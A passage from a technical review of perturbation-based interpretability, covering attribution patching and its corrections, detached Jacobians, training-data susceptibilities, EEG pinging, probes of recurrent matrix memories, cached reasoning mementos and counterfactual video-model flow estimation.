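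The mirror case starts at x = 8, where the output is 0.982 and the slope is again 0.0177. Based on this slope, setting the input to zero should change the output by −0.14, but the actual change is −0.96. The unit is saturated at x = 8, so small changes to its input barely affect the output, while removing the input brings the output close to zero.

This is a problem for any method that ranks components by slope. Moon scores neurons partly by the squared derivative of their activation with respect to the input. In his toy networks, saturation lowered these scores and moved the highest-ranked internal direction to other neurons. He suggests directions with very low scores as candidates for pruning, but a saturated unit may have a low score and still be essential.

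### Attribution patching

Linear response has its most common use in patching. Exhaustive patching requires a separate run for every component, which means millions to billions of forward passes in the largest models, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces these runs with a first-order estimate. For component i,

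estimate = gᵢ · (aᵢ(donor) − aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the component's activation in the original run, aᵢ(donor) is its activation in the donor run, and gᵢ is the gradient of the recorded quantity at aᵢ. In the example of the boy with the keys, the researcher runs the singular and the plural sentence once each, and performs one backward pass from log p("locks") − log p("lock"). Multiplying gradients by differences then gives an estimate for every head and every hidden state.

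The estimates can be poor. Zhang and Wang compared them with real patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. On their main measure, the average absolute error for the five components with the largest real effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of real effects.

Results also vary between architectures. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) checked attribution patching on two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation with real patching was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so validating the method on one model does not establish that it works on another.

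Kramár and colleagues traced many of the missed components to two causes. One is saturated attention, where the gradient through the softmax is tiny even though a real patch would change where the head attends. The other is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. For example, if the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.6, the real total is +0.4. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is −1.0 instead, the estimated total is zero and the component appears to have no effect.

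The modified method, AtP\*, addresses both problems. For queries and keys, it calculates the new attention weights explicitly and uses the gradient only for the steps after the softmax. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass several times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. A component whose effects cancel exactly in the ordinary gradient will usually have a clearly nonzero estimate in some of these passes. AtP\* outperformed plain attribution patching, which itself outperformed every other fast method in the comparison.

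### Following the path of the patch

A more general repair uses derivatives at several points on the way from the original activation to the donor's. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact response is

R(d) = ∫₀¹ ∇F(h + td)·d dt

Integrated gradients approximates this integral by averaging the gradient at several values of t. Zhang and Wang instead add the Hessian term at the starting point. They compute the gradient g, differentiate g·d to obtain the Hessian-vector product Hd, and take half of its dot product with d. This takes one extra backward pass and doesn't require the full Hessian. For large perturbations, they divide the path into K steps and apply the correction at each one, which divides the bound on the remaining error by K².

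The threshold unit illustrates all of these. For the step from 0 to 4, they give the following estimates.

| Estimate | Value | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the start | 0.07 | 1 |
| Slope and curvature at the start | 0.21 | 2 |
| Slope and curvature in two half-steps | 0.44 | 4 |
| Slope at the midpoint | 0.42 | 1 |
| Average slope at four points | 0.48 | 4 |
| True change | 0.48 | none |

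The midpoint estimate is surprisingly accurate for a method that needs only one gradient. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that midpoint gradients closely track the effect of patching whole states. It also shows that when a dataset contains every pair of prompts in both directions, the usual estimate has about twice the error of the midpoint estimate, with the opposite sign. Freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the patching effect in these experiments, so the sharpest nonlinearity in the network contributed little. An intervention that redirects attention may be much harder to approximate.

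All the methods that follow a path need separate passes for each component, because each component has its own path, whereas plain attribution patching needs only one pass to cover all components.

The table below gives some of the errors Zhang and Wang report, in percent. In indirect object identification (IOI), a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the perturbation swaps the names. In the factual task, the perturbation replaces the third token with a random one.

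| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrections | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

A single correction more than doubled the error for Pythia on IOI, where the perturbation was so large that the quadratic term overshot. Taking five smaller steps fixed this. When each method used ten backward passes per head, the multi-step correction and integrated gradients tied on seven of nine tasks and the correction did better on two, so the choice between them matters little. Zhang and Wang left integrated gradients out at the larger scale because it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task, although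 they ran the five-step correction there, which nominally needs the same amount of compute.

The factual results are harder to explain. With enough steps, both methods should converge to the real effect. On Pythia their errors are nearly equal, which suggests that they have almost converged, but their estimates are still far from the patching result. The gradient may change very abruptly at some point on the path, or much of the error may come from something other than curvature. The bound on the Taylor remainder does not distinguish between these explanations.

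Zhang and Wang also tested a method that takes less compute, correcting each MLP neuron using only the curvature of its own activation function. This produced errors above 750%. Across three model families, the curvature of the full path to the output was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). Most of the error came from how the later layers responded to the patch, so a correction has to include those layers.

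### Deciding what to check

The size of the Hessian term relative to the linear one gives some warning of a bad estimate. Zhang and Wang define the score

|dᵀHd| / (2|g·d|)

and treat values above roughly 0.3 as suspect. The threshold unit scores 1.9 for a step of 4. On Pythia-410M, this cutoff caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were actually bad. The score cannot detect the ReLU problem described above, because there both the slope and the curvature are zero.

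In GPT-2, for example, an attention head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th among all heads by its real effect on the IOI task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its score of 1.32 was well above the cutoff, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On the same task, correcting only components with a score above 0.1 achieved 97% of the gain from correcting everything, with 28% of the computation.

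Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use real patches to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. The method therefore measures a small representative sample exactly, adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate, and uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer of up to 14,336 neurons, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

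The sample has to be representative, because shifting the other estimates by the median error of the largest components made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on earlier prompts are even riskier. They cut the error in each head's average effect by 75% to 79% for factual completion, but raised it by 52% for IOI on Qwen2.5-7B.

Other repairs change how gradients pass through the network. RelP replaces gradients with propagation coefficients, and GIM alters how gradients flow through softmax and normalisation. In Zhang and Wang's comparison, GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. However, GIM was designed to find important connections between components rather than to estimate each component's effect.

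Given these results, Kramár and colleagues seem right to propose attribution patching as a filter that selects components for real patching. Real patching will expose the false positives, but it won't reveal components that the filter wrongly discarded, so their paper also provides a way to bound the probability that any remain.

### Detached Jacobians

Some linear maps reproduce a network's output almost perfectly but still predict its responses badly. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) constructs one by treating the divisor in each normalisation step, the gates in the activation functions and the attention weights as constants during differentiation, which leaves the forward pass unchanged. The resulting "detached" Jacobian has one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the products gives the network's final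 output vector. For several Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the relative error of this reconstruction was about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic.

Detaching the sigmoid in the activation function x·sigmoid(x), which means treating it as a constant, leaves out part of the slope. At x = −1.28 the sigmoid equals 0.22, so the detached function is 0.22x. This gives the correct output of −0.28 but a slope of 0.22, whereas the true slope is zero because the function has its minimum there. Increasing x by 0.5 raises the true output by 0.03, and decreasing x by 0.5 raises it by 0.02. The detached slope predicts changes of +0.11 and −0.11, so the first prediction is too large and the second has the wrong sign.

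Normalisation causes a similar discrepancy. Doubling the input of a normalisation layer leaves its output essentially unchanged, because the divisor doubles too. The detached Jacobian holds the divisor fixed, so it predicts that the output doubles. It also holds the attention weights fixed, so it cannot represent a perturbation that works by redirecting attention.

Exact reproduction at one input is a weak requirement in any case. For an input x and output y, the matrix

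A = yxᵀ / ‖x‖²

satisfies Ax = y for every network whatsoever. It also predicts no response to any perturbation perpendicular to x. Only comparisons with perturbed runs can show whether a linear map predicts responses, and Golden states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input itself, not in its neighbourhood.

It can still describe how an output came about, given the gates and attention weights the network produced. Golden decomposed the matrices for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" into their most important directions and translated these into tokens. Many were words that could plausibly come next, such as "most", while others related to bridges and the local geography. This is closer to direct readout than to response readout, because it breaks the existing output into parts rather than estimating the effect of a change.

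### Perturbing the training data

First-order response can also be estimated for changes in the training data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a small shift in that data, for example towards computer code, would affect parts of the network. The weights are no longer frozen here, so this falls outside the definition of a perturbation used so far.

They work with a posterior, a probability distribution over weights that favours those with a low loss. In practice they restrict it to the neighbourhood of the trained weights. Let L be the loss on the current data, L′ the loss on the new data, and s the share of new data in the mixture. Let φ be a quantity that depends on the weights, such as how much the loss rises when only the weights of one attention head move. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes with s, starting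 from s = 0:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/ds = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

Here n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the posterior favours low loss. The covariance on the right involves only the original posterior, so estimating it doesn't require training on the new data. It requires only sampling weights near the trained ones, by gradient descent with added noise, and recording how φ and the difference in loss vary together.

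A model with a single weight w shows why this works. Let the loss be aw²/2 on the current data and a(w − 1)²/2 on the new data, and let φ be w itself. With a flat prior, the posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβa), and L′ − L equals −aw plus a constant, so the formula gives χ = 1/(nβ). We can also calculate χ directly. The mixed loss is lowest at w = s, so the average of w increases at rate 1 with s, and dividing this rate by nβ also gives χ = 1/(nβ).

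Baker and colleagues applied this to a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and sixteen attention heads. They estimated a susceptibility for each combination of head and token in context, and looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. In each layer, one pattern accounted for more than 95% of the variance, but much of the interest is in the smaller patterns. According to *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), the second pattern connects repeated sequences in the text with the induction circuit, a group of heads that continues such sequences by copying what followed them earlier.

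Wang and Murfet then used the linear relation in reverse. If a change ds in the data mixture produces a change χ·ds in the network's structure, the pseudoinverse of the matrix χ gives the smallest change in the data for a desired change in structure. Giving more weight to the tokens this calculation selected made the induction circuit form earlier in training, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. They also trained small transformers on a bracket-matching task that two algorithms solve perfectly. Changing the training data according to the susceptibilities shifted the proportion of models that learned each algorithm. Because these experiments changed the training itself, they are better evidence for the approach than the covariances alone, although they test the direction of the predicted effect more than its size.

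A response to a change in training may also depend on chance, such as the order of the training examples. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) measured how reproducible such responses are in a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. He took 114 checkpoints (model states saved at different stages of training) and trained each for 200 steps with triple the weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. He did this three times per checkpoint, using a different sequence of examples each time, and paired each run with a control that used the same sequence and the original weight decay. The response was the difference in log test loss between the two runs.

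After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93.4% of the combined variance from checkpoints and repetitions. The share fell to 59.4% after 1,000 steps and 53.1% after 2,000, because the differences between checkpoints grew much more slowly than the random variation between repetitions.

Truong changed the optimiser, not the data, and let training continue. A susceptibility concerns an average over weights near a fixed checkpoint, so this experiment does not test susceptibilities directly. Repeating the sampling would show how noisy a susceptibility estimate is, but not how much real training runs vary around the average.

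Truong also tried to predict the responses from fifteen statistics measured directly from each checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients. Within a training run, the statistics helped predict which checkpoints would respond more strongly than others, beyond what could be predicted from the loss and the size of the weights. They also appeared to give a 16.1% improvement in matching checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike. But the improvement was at least as large in 30% of control analyses, in which he shuffled the relevant part of the statistics between runs.

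## Experiments on memories with known contents

An experimenter who chooses what a memory contains can check whether each later attempt to read it is correct. Neuroscientists ran an influential perturbation experiment of this kind on human volunteers, and the debate over what it showed also applies to neural networks.

### Pinging the brain

Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working memory guided behaviour*, had people remember the orientations of two striped patterns while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). During the memory delay, they flashed an image that carried no information about either orientation and tried to decode the orientations from the brain's response, a technique called pinging.

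In one experiment with 30 people, a cue indicated which pattern would be tested, so they could forget the other. In another, 19 people had to use both orientations, one after the other, so the second was temporarily unattended but still relevant. The researchers could decode this unattended orientation from the voltage at the electrodes only after the flash. The flash did not make patterns decodable when people were free to forget them. Stronger coding in the response also went with more accurate answers. Wolff and colleagues concluded that the brain had held the unattended orientation in an "activity-silent" form, such as short-lived changes in synapses, which can shape later activity without producing any themselves.

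This procedure differs from measuring the response R(d) in that the decoder receives F(h + d) without F(h) subtracted, because a brain cannot go through the same moment twice, with and without the flash. The signal therefore still contains anything that the ongoing activity reveals.

Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent, working memories*, reanalysed the recordings and found the unattended orientation in that ongoing activity. Alpha power, the strength of oscillations between 8 and 12 Hz, carried the orientation most clearly and did so throughout the delay. The voltage gave weaker evidence. With all trials pooled, decoding in the 200 ms before the flash just missed significance (p = 0.06, against p = 0.48 for forgotten patterns). In the half of the sessions with the best decoding early in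 the delay, the orientation could also be decoded just before the flash (p = 0.039), while forgotten patterns still could not. Barbosa et al. chose these sessions using one half of the trials and tested the other half, so the selection alone does not explain the result.

Decoding could then improve after the flash without any silent storage, because decoding depends on the ratio of signal to noise and the flash made the voltage vary less from trial to trial. In a simulation, Barbosa and colleagues cut the standard deviation of the noise from 0.75 to 0.525 and left the signal unchanged. This raised the ratio by 43% and produced an apparent reactivation in the decoding results. Alternatively, the flash may strengthen a pattern of activity that recurrent connections were already sustaining.

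Part of the effect may come from data processing. To remove slow drifts, EEG researchers often subtract each trial's average voltage during a baseline period. If that period already contains a code for the memory, the subtraction adds a sign-reversed copy of the code to everything that follows. When Barbosa and colleagues used an earlier baseline, they saw no visible increase in decoding after the flash. In a *Correction* (2022), they withdrew one of their own graphs, which had seemed to show reactivation only in sessions with a sustained code, because baselining had invalidated its significance test.

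### Amplified activity or a silent trace

Failing to decode anything before the ping is weak evidence for silent storage, because more data or a better signal may make decoding possible. Other predictions distinguish the two accounts more clearly.

Barbosa and colleagues simulated a network of spiking neurons that held a memory in silent synaptic traces. A ping revived the memory on some trials and did nothing on others, so activity varied more between trials after the ping. In a similar network that kept the memory active, activity varied less after the ping, as it did in people after a visual flash. In data from six people, variability rose after a magnetic pulse to the brain. This could point to silent traces, but small shifts in the position of the magnetic coil might also explain the rise.

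The accounts also differ on forgotten items. In existing models of silent storage, activity changes the synapses whether or not the item remains relevant, so a ping should revive some forgotten items too. It did not, which counts somewhat against the silent account. In a later experiment with coloured discs, *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* (2024), the ping revealed both the colour that a cue had selected and the one it had not, but alpha power carried a sustained trace of only the selected colour. This looks more like silent storage, although the missing alpha trace for the unselected colour is again a null result.

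Another test would be to train a decoder on activity just before the ping. If the ping only reduces noise, that decoder should also work on the response to the ping. *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography* (2015) found that decoding did not transfer between the response to the original pattern and the response to the ping, but the response to the original pattern reflects perception rather than the delay. The question remains open, and *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout* (Karabay, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) still lists both explanations.

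Silent storage is possible in principle. In *Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory*, Khanjanianpak and Valizadeh (2026) simulated 2,000 neurons whose synapses stay active for a few steps after a neuron fires. After every neuron fell silent, activity restarted without outside input in some runs but not in others. Activity at the first silent moment was zero in both cases, so no decoder could use it to tell them apart, but a count based on the leftover synaptic states predicted almost perfectly whether activity would restart.

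EEG cannot observe synapses. In an artificial network, a researcher can save the entire memory, edit it, and run the same query again.

### Recall that the probes missed

Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, trained a small recurrent model to remember 32 new pairs in every sequence. The sequence arranges 32 random tokens in a cycle and gives the successor of each, and a query then names one token and asks for its successor. The model, a variant of an architecture called DeltaNet, has two blocks, each with a 64 × 64 matrix S as its memory. When a pair with key k and value v arrives, the matrix becomes

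S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

where β sets the strength of the update. The first term erases some or all of what the memory held under k, and the second writes the new value. Every sequence has new pairs, so the frozen weights cannot contain the answers.

Larson took the most probable of the 32 possible values as the model's answer, so chance accuracy is 3.1%. Accuracy averaged 99.95% over three training runs and stayed above 99.8% in each run when filler stretched the sequence to 1,798 tokens. Larson then saved both matrices after the last pair, set one to zero, and presented only the query. Accuracy fell to 3.4%, 0.1% and 0.02% in the three runs when the first block's matrix, S₀, was set to zero, but stayed above 99% when the second block's matrix, S₁, was set to zero instead.

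Two of the low scores are far below chance, so those models were not guessing at random. They may have repeated the token in the query, which is among the 32 candidates but is never the right answer.

To read the values directly, Larson fitted ridge regressions on 24,576 examples and tested them on 4,096 queries. A recovery counted as successful if the predicted value vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true one. The control used shuffled training data.

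| Input to the probe | Mean cosine | Shuffled control | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₀ times the first block's query | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0% |
| S₁ times a query computed from the embeddings | 0.165 | 0.105 | 0% |
| S₁ times its query in the full run | 0.167 | 0.104 | 0% |
| Hidden state before the final matrix | 0.894 | 0.094 | 67.4% |

The hidden state contains the value in nearly linear form, as expected just before the model has to output it. The probes on the matrices barely beat their controls. Larson chose the regularisation strength on the same queries used for scoring, which could only have raised the probes' scores.

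Larson warns that these failures do not show that the storage is nonlinear or that every linear readout would fail. Another reason for caution is that only one probe used S₀, the matrix that recall depends on, and it received the 64 numbers in the product of S₀ and a query, not the matrix's full 4,096. If that query differs from the one the model uses to retrieve the pair, the product may contain little of the right value, as the earlier associative-memory example shows.

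Zeroing S₀ shows that recall depends on it, but does not identify the value stored under any particular key. A transformer of similar size never learned the task, even in a search over eleven configurations, but Larson could not determine why, so the study does not show that matrix memories are better than others.

### Associations the model could not retrieve

Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, found roughly the opposite in another matrix memory. The model was an mLSTM, a recurrent network that also stores keys and values in a matrix, with one block and about 78,000 parameters. It had to recall pairs from sequences of 512 tokens, 80% of which were distractors. On this task, accuracy stays at chance (about 3%) for hundreds or thousands of training steps, then suddenly rises above 90%. The runs that had not improved by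 the end of training were failed models with intact memories to examine.

Some runs used a modified read step, NS5, which makes the matrix's main directions more equal in strength before the query reads it. These runs were more likely to improve suddenly within the training budget.

For each pair, Aquino-Michaels took the key k that the model had computed when it stored the pair, multiplied it by the current memory matrix C, and trained a ridge regression to predict the value token from kᵀC. The regression was tested on sequences not used to train it. The control used the key from a different pair in the same sequence.

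| Models | Model's accuracy | Decoded, right key | Decoded, wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 failed, ordinary read | 3–14% | 52.3% | 5.2% |
| 7 failed, NS5 | about 3% | 52.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 successful, ordinary read | 93.3% | 88.4% | 5.0% |
| 9 successful, NS5 | 97.1% | 98.3% | 5.0% |

Aquino-Michaels concludes that the failed models had stored much of the information but had not learned to read it. Adding only a better read step, NS5, to twelve trained models that answered at chance left all twelve at chance.

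A more direct test would give a failed model the right query. Aquino-Michaels tried this by replacing the query with the stored key during the forward pass, but the replacement reduced the accuracy of successful models from 93–97% to 19–40%, so it could not serve as a test of the failed ones. Adding a small multiple of the stored key to the ordinary query would disturb the model less.

The 52% figure also needs a control that the study does not describe. Decoding worked only with the key from the value token's position, where an earlier convolution had already mixed the key and value tokens. That key may therefore already carry information about the value, which the regression could recover from the product of the key and C even if C had never stored the pair. The wrong-key control does not rule this out, because it replaces the whole key. Combining the right key with a memory from another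 sequence would show how much of the 52% comes from the memory.

With that reservation, the two studies show that a probe's accuracy is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a network can retrieve. Larson's memory works although the probes miss its contents, while a probe can read half the associations in memories that Aquino-Michaels's failed models can hardly use. Both probe results depend heavily on the vector that multiplies the matrix. Larson's probes might have succeeded with the stored keys, and Aquino-Michaels's regression failed with keys from other positions. Even the successful mLSTMs with an ordinary read answered more queries correctly (93.3%) than the regression could decode (88.4%).

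### Passcodes in a compressed cache

A language model's cache also holds information that its text does not show. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, called a memento, after each. The software then deletes the block from the cache but keeps the memento's keys and values, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block.

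To find out what these keys and values retain, the researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of a real reasoning trace on competition mathematics. They ran the trace through the model and trained an MLP probe to predict each digit from the cached states of a later memento. The text of the mementos was unrelated to the passcode. The researchers used 15,000 examples per model, and no passcode in the test set had appeared in training.

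| Memento probed | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| First, written before the passcode | chance | chance |
| Second, written with the passcode in view | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third, written after its deletion | 26.7% | 23.0% |

Chance is 10% per digit. The first memento is a good control because it comes from the same trace and the same kind of position, but the model computed it before the passcode existed. Recovering the passcode from it would have indicated a leak in the experimental setup.

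The third memento could get the passcode only through the second memento's cached states. In both models the fourth layer showed almost no trace of it (10.8% and 12.8%), while the last layer reached 26.5% and 22.4%. In a toy transformer, the signal persisted for up to seven mementos and was as strong early in training as late. Kontonis and colleagues infer that the signal comes from the architecture and not from anything the model learned.

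Even so, little information survives. If errors on the five digits were independent, an accuracy of 26.7% per digit would recover the whole passcode about once in 700 attempts, compared with about once in eight for the second memento of the same model.

The passcode was irrelevant to the mathematics, so the probe cannot show whether the hidden channel matters for reasoning. To test that separately, the researchers discarded the cache after each memento and recomputed the memento's keys and values from its text, the prompt and earlier mementos, without the original block. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

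Kontonis and colleagues attribute the drop to lost information about the blocks. But the model had trained on mementos computed with the block in view, so the recomputed states differed from those in training. That difference could have lowered accuracy even if the missing information was useless. The normal accuracy figure comes from 64 repetitions, and the figure for recomputed states comes from eight. Replacing a memento's cached states with states computed with a different block in view would help separate the effect of lost information from the effect of this difference from training.

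### Swapping the memory for a wrong one

Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, made substitutions of this sort in models that process video. At the moment when a model reads its memory, they replace the retrieved value and leave the query, the earlier computation and the weights unchanged. If S₀ now stands for the score without memory content and S(v) for the score with value v, the recovery is

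ρ(v) = (S(v) − S₀) / (S(correct) − S₀)

If recovery is near 1, a wrong memory helps as much as the correct one, so the benefit does not depend on the memory's specific content. Recovery near 0 means that the benefit does depend on that content.

The main experiments use a frozen copy of DINO-WM, a model that predicts an image encoder's features for future views of a scene. A small trained memory stores earlier states and retrieves them when the camera returns to a place. The error is the cosine distance between the predicted features and those from the earlier visit. On 933 such returns in the Ego-Exo4D dataset, the correct memory reduced the error from 0.851 to 0.456.

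| Replacement for the correct memory | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Average of all training memories | 100% |
| Random sample resembling training memories | 97% |
| Real memory from another scene | 93% |
| Constant vector optimised on training returns | 40% |
| Random vector | 1% |
| Zero | 0% |

Almost none of the benefit came from information about the particular place. The average memory also recovered 101% of the benefit on 7-Scenes, where training and test scenes were different, and 70% on TUM, though the TUM estimate is based on two recordings and has an interval from 59% to 94%. A second model, V-JEPA 2, behaved similarly, with an error of 0.131 without memory, 0.044 with the correct memory and 0.046 with a wrong one.

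Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the memory repairs the model's representation in a general way. As they moved the average memory away from real training memories, recovery on Ego-Exo4D fell from 102% to 1%. When they kept the injected vector's size fixed and only rotated it, recovery also fell, to 29% after a quarter of the full rotation and 2% after half, so the vector's size alone cannot explain the benefit.

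The optimised constant's 40% is puzzling, because the average memory is also a single fixed vector and reproduces the whole gain. They take the 40% as evidence that even a trained fixed input cannot reproduce the gain, but the optimisation probably stopped well short of the best constant.

In WorldMem, which generates Minecraft video and has a built-in memory of past frames, context mattered more. Across 1,000 cases, a frame from another place on the same journey recovered 94.1% of the benefit in image quality. The average content from the same scene recovered 62.3%, and a frame from a different journey and landscape recovered 43.7%. WorldMem has no way to switch its memory off, so the baseline is memory content set to zero, which may itself disturb the model.

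SAM 2, which tracks an object through a video, needs the correct content in its memory. It keeps a spatial memory of the object's appearance and outline, along with a compact summary called an object pointer. On ten DAVIS videos, a wrong spatial memory reduced the segmentation score from 0.926 to 0.182, about the same as no content at all (0.173). The drop was clear in eight of the videos. In the other two, the current frame contained enough evidence to find the object. In 100 cases from the MOSEv2 dataset where an object disappeared and returned, the score on its return fell from 0.459 to zero.

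These experiments use different tasks and measures, so Tiwari and colleagues do not rank the models by how much they depend on specific content. Replacing only one read can also understate this dependence. In one set of tests on DINO-WM, recovery fell from 102% to 89% when they replaced ten consecutive reads, rather than one, with memories from the wrong scene.

A single model's dependence on a memory can also vary with the situation. Replacing SAM 2's object pointer with another object's pointer made no difference on the DAVIS frames, where the object was usually visible. In the 49 MOSEv2 cases where the intact model found the returning object, the same replacement lowered the score from 0.910 to 0.757.

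## Perturbing video and world models

Motion is a good test case for response readout because researchers can check what a video model computes against where each visible point actually moves from one frame to the next. They know this either because people labelled the motion by hand or because a simulator produced the video.

### Tracking a mark between two frames

Optical flow is the displacement of each visible point between two frames. Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, read it from a frozen video predictor without labelled motion. Their predictor receives all of frame one but only about 1% of frame two, as small square patches, and has to fill in the rest. These patches reveal little about what the scene looks like but can show how things have moved, so the network has to infer this motion and apply it to the objects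 in frame one.

To find out where a point p goes, the researcher runs the predictor once on the original frames. The researcher then adds a small coloured mark to frame one at p, runs the predictor again with the same patches of frame two, and subtracts one prediction from the other. The largest difference should be where the mark ended up. Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, write this as

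flow(p) = argmax |Ψ(x₁ + δₚ, x₂′) − Ψ(x₁, x₂′)| − p

where Ψ is the predictor, x₁ is frame one, δₚ is the mark, x₂′ stands for the visible patches of frame two, and argmax returns the location of the largest value.

Suppose each frame is a grid of three rows and four columns. An object of brightness 5 fills the first two cells of row 1, and all other cells are 0. Between the frames, the object moves one row down and two columns to the right. The researcher adds 2 to the cell in row 1, column 2, and the difference between the two predictions is as follows.

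| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The peak is in row 2, column 4. Subtracting the mark's original position, (1, 2), from (2, 4) gives a shift of one row down and two columns to the right, which is correct. Both cells of the object have the same brightness, so comparing the brightness of single cells could not have shown which of them moved to column 4.

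This experiment perturbs the input rather than a hidden state, but it is still a close test of response readout because the weights are frozen, the two runs differ only in the perturbation, and the researcher knows the true motion. A fixed mark contains no information about the motion, and the argmax is a fixed rule that cannot have been trained on labelled examples.

The experiment marks the input and records the network's final output, so it does not show which layer represents the motion. It also doesn't show that the network represents motion separately from the moving objects, because a predictor that moves surfaces correctly should also move the marks on them. If the mark moves correctly, that is good evidence that the network computes the motion and uses it, but not that it stores a map of the flow anywhere.

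### Finite marks and derivatives

Bear and colleagues describe two ways the method can fail. One of the visible patches may cover the place where the mark should land, which can keep the network from drawing it there. Repeating the procedure with different random patches and averaging the results helps. The mark may also be so large that it looks fake rather than part of the surface, or too small for the network to detect.

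They suggested avoiding the choice of size by using derivatives. The Jacobian of the predictor gives the sensitivity of every pixel in frame two to every pixel in frame one. For each point q in frame two, the derivative version looks for the point in frame one with the greatest influence on it:

flow at q = q − argmaxₚ ∂Ψ(q)/∂x₁(p)

If the response in the grid example is proportional to the mark, the sensitivity of the cell in row 2, column 4 to the marked cell is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the formula gives the same displacement as before. The object has moved away from the cell in row 1, column 1 and uncovered the background there, so no cell in frame one has much influence on that cell, and the method labels the flow there as undefined.

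The derivative version therefore detects points that come into view (disocclusion), while a finite mark detects points that disappear (occlusion). The difference comes from the direction of the search, not from the size of the perturbation. Fixing p and looking for the largest derivative anywhere in frame two would detect occlusion too.

For frames of 256 × 256 pixels, the Jacobian has about 4.3 billion entries, even ignoring colour. Bear and colleagues recommend it because software can compute many derivatives in parallel, whereas they run their finite marks through the network one at a time. But finite marks can also run in batches, and each needs only one forward pass beyond the shared unperturbed run. Derivatives have a clearer advantage for tracing a single point in frame two back to its source, because one backward pass gives that point's sensitivity to every pixel in frame one.

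Both versions also pick up responses that have nothing to do with the mark's own movement. In one dimension, suppose that the predictor shifts everything by m, so its prediction at q is x₁(q − m). If the network infers m partly from frame one, the derivative with respect to the pixel at p is

[1 if p = q − m, otherwise 0] − x₁′(q − m) · ∂m/∂x₁(p)

The 1 represents the mark moving with its surface. The other term appears because the mark slightly changes the motion the network infers, which shifts the rest of the picture. This term is zero on a uniform surface and can be large at sharp edges, where it may produce false peaks.

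Bear and colleagues illustrated the derivative version with flow maps for several real videos, but they had no true flow to compare the maps with. The later methods with benchmark scores use finite marks, so there is little evidence that derivatives are more accurate in practice.

Other perturbations reveal other properties of a scene. Bear and colleagues outline an object in a single picture by copying one patch of the object, slightly displaced, into an otherwise empty second frame and having the predictor complete the frame. Whatever moves with the patch counts as part of the object. If one object rests on another, both may move, so the researchers add a patch that holds the other object still. To estimate depth, they simulate a small sideways camera movement, which shifts near surfaces more than distant ones. They could also have used a derivative, but their flow estimator worked better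 when the simulated shift exceeded one pixel.

### Learning which mark to use

*Self-Supervised Learning of Motion Concepts by Optimizing Counterfactuals* (Stojanov, Wendt and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed mark with one that adapts to the image. Its method, Opt-CWM, uses a small MLP that takes the frozen predictor's encoding of the patch around the point and outputs the colour and width of a Gaussian spot. The rest of the procedure is nearly the same.

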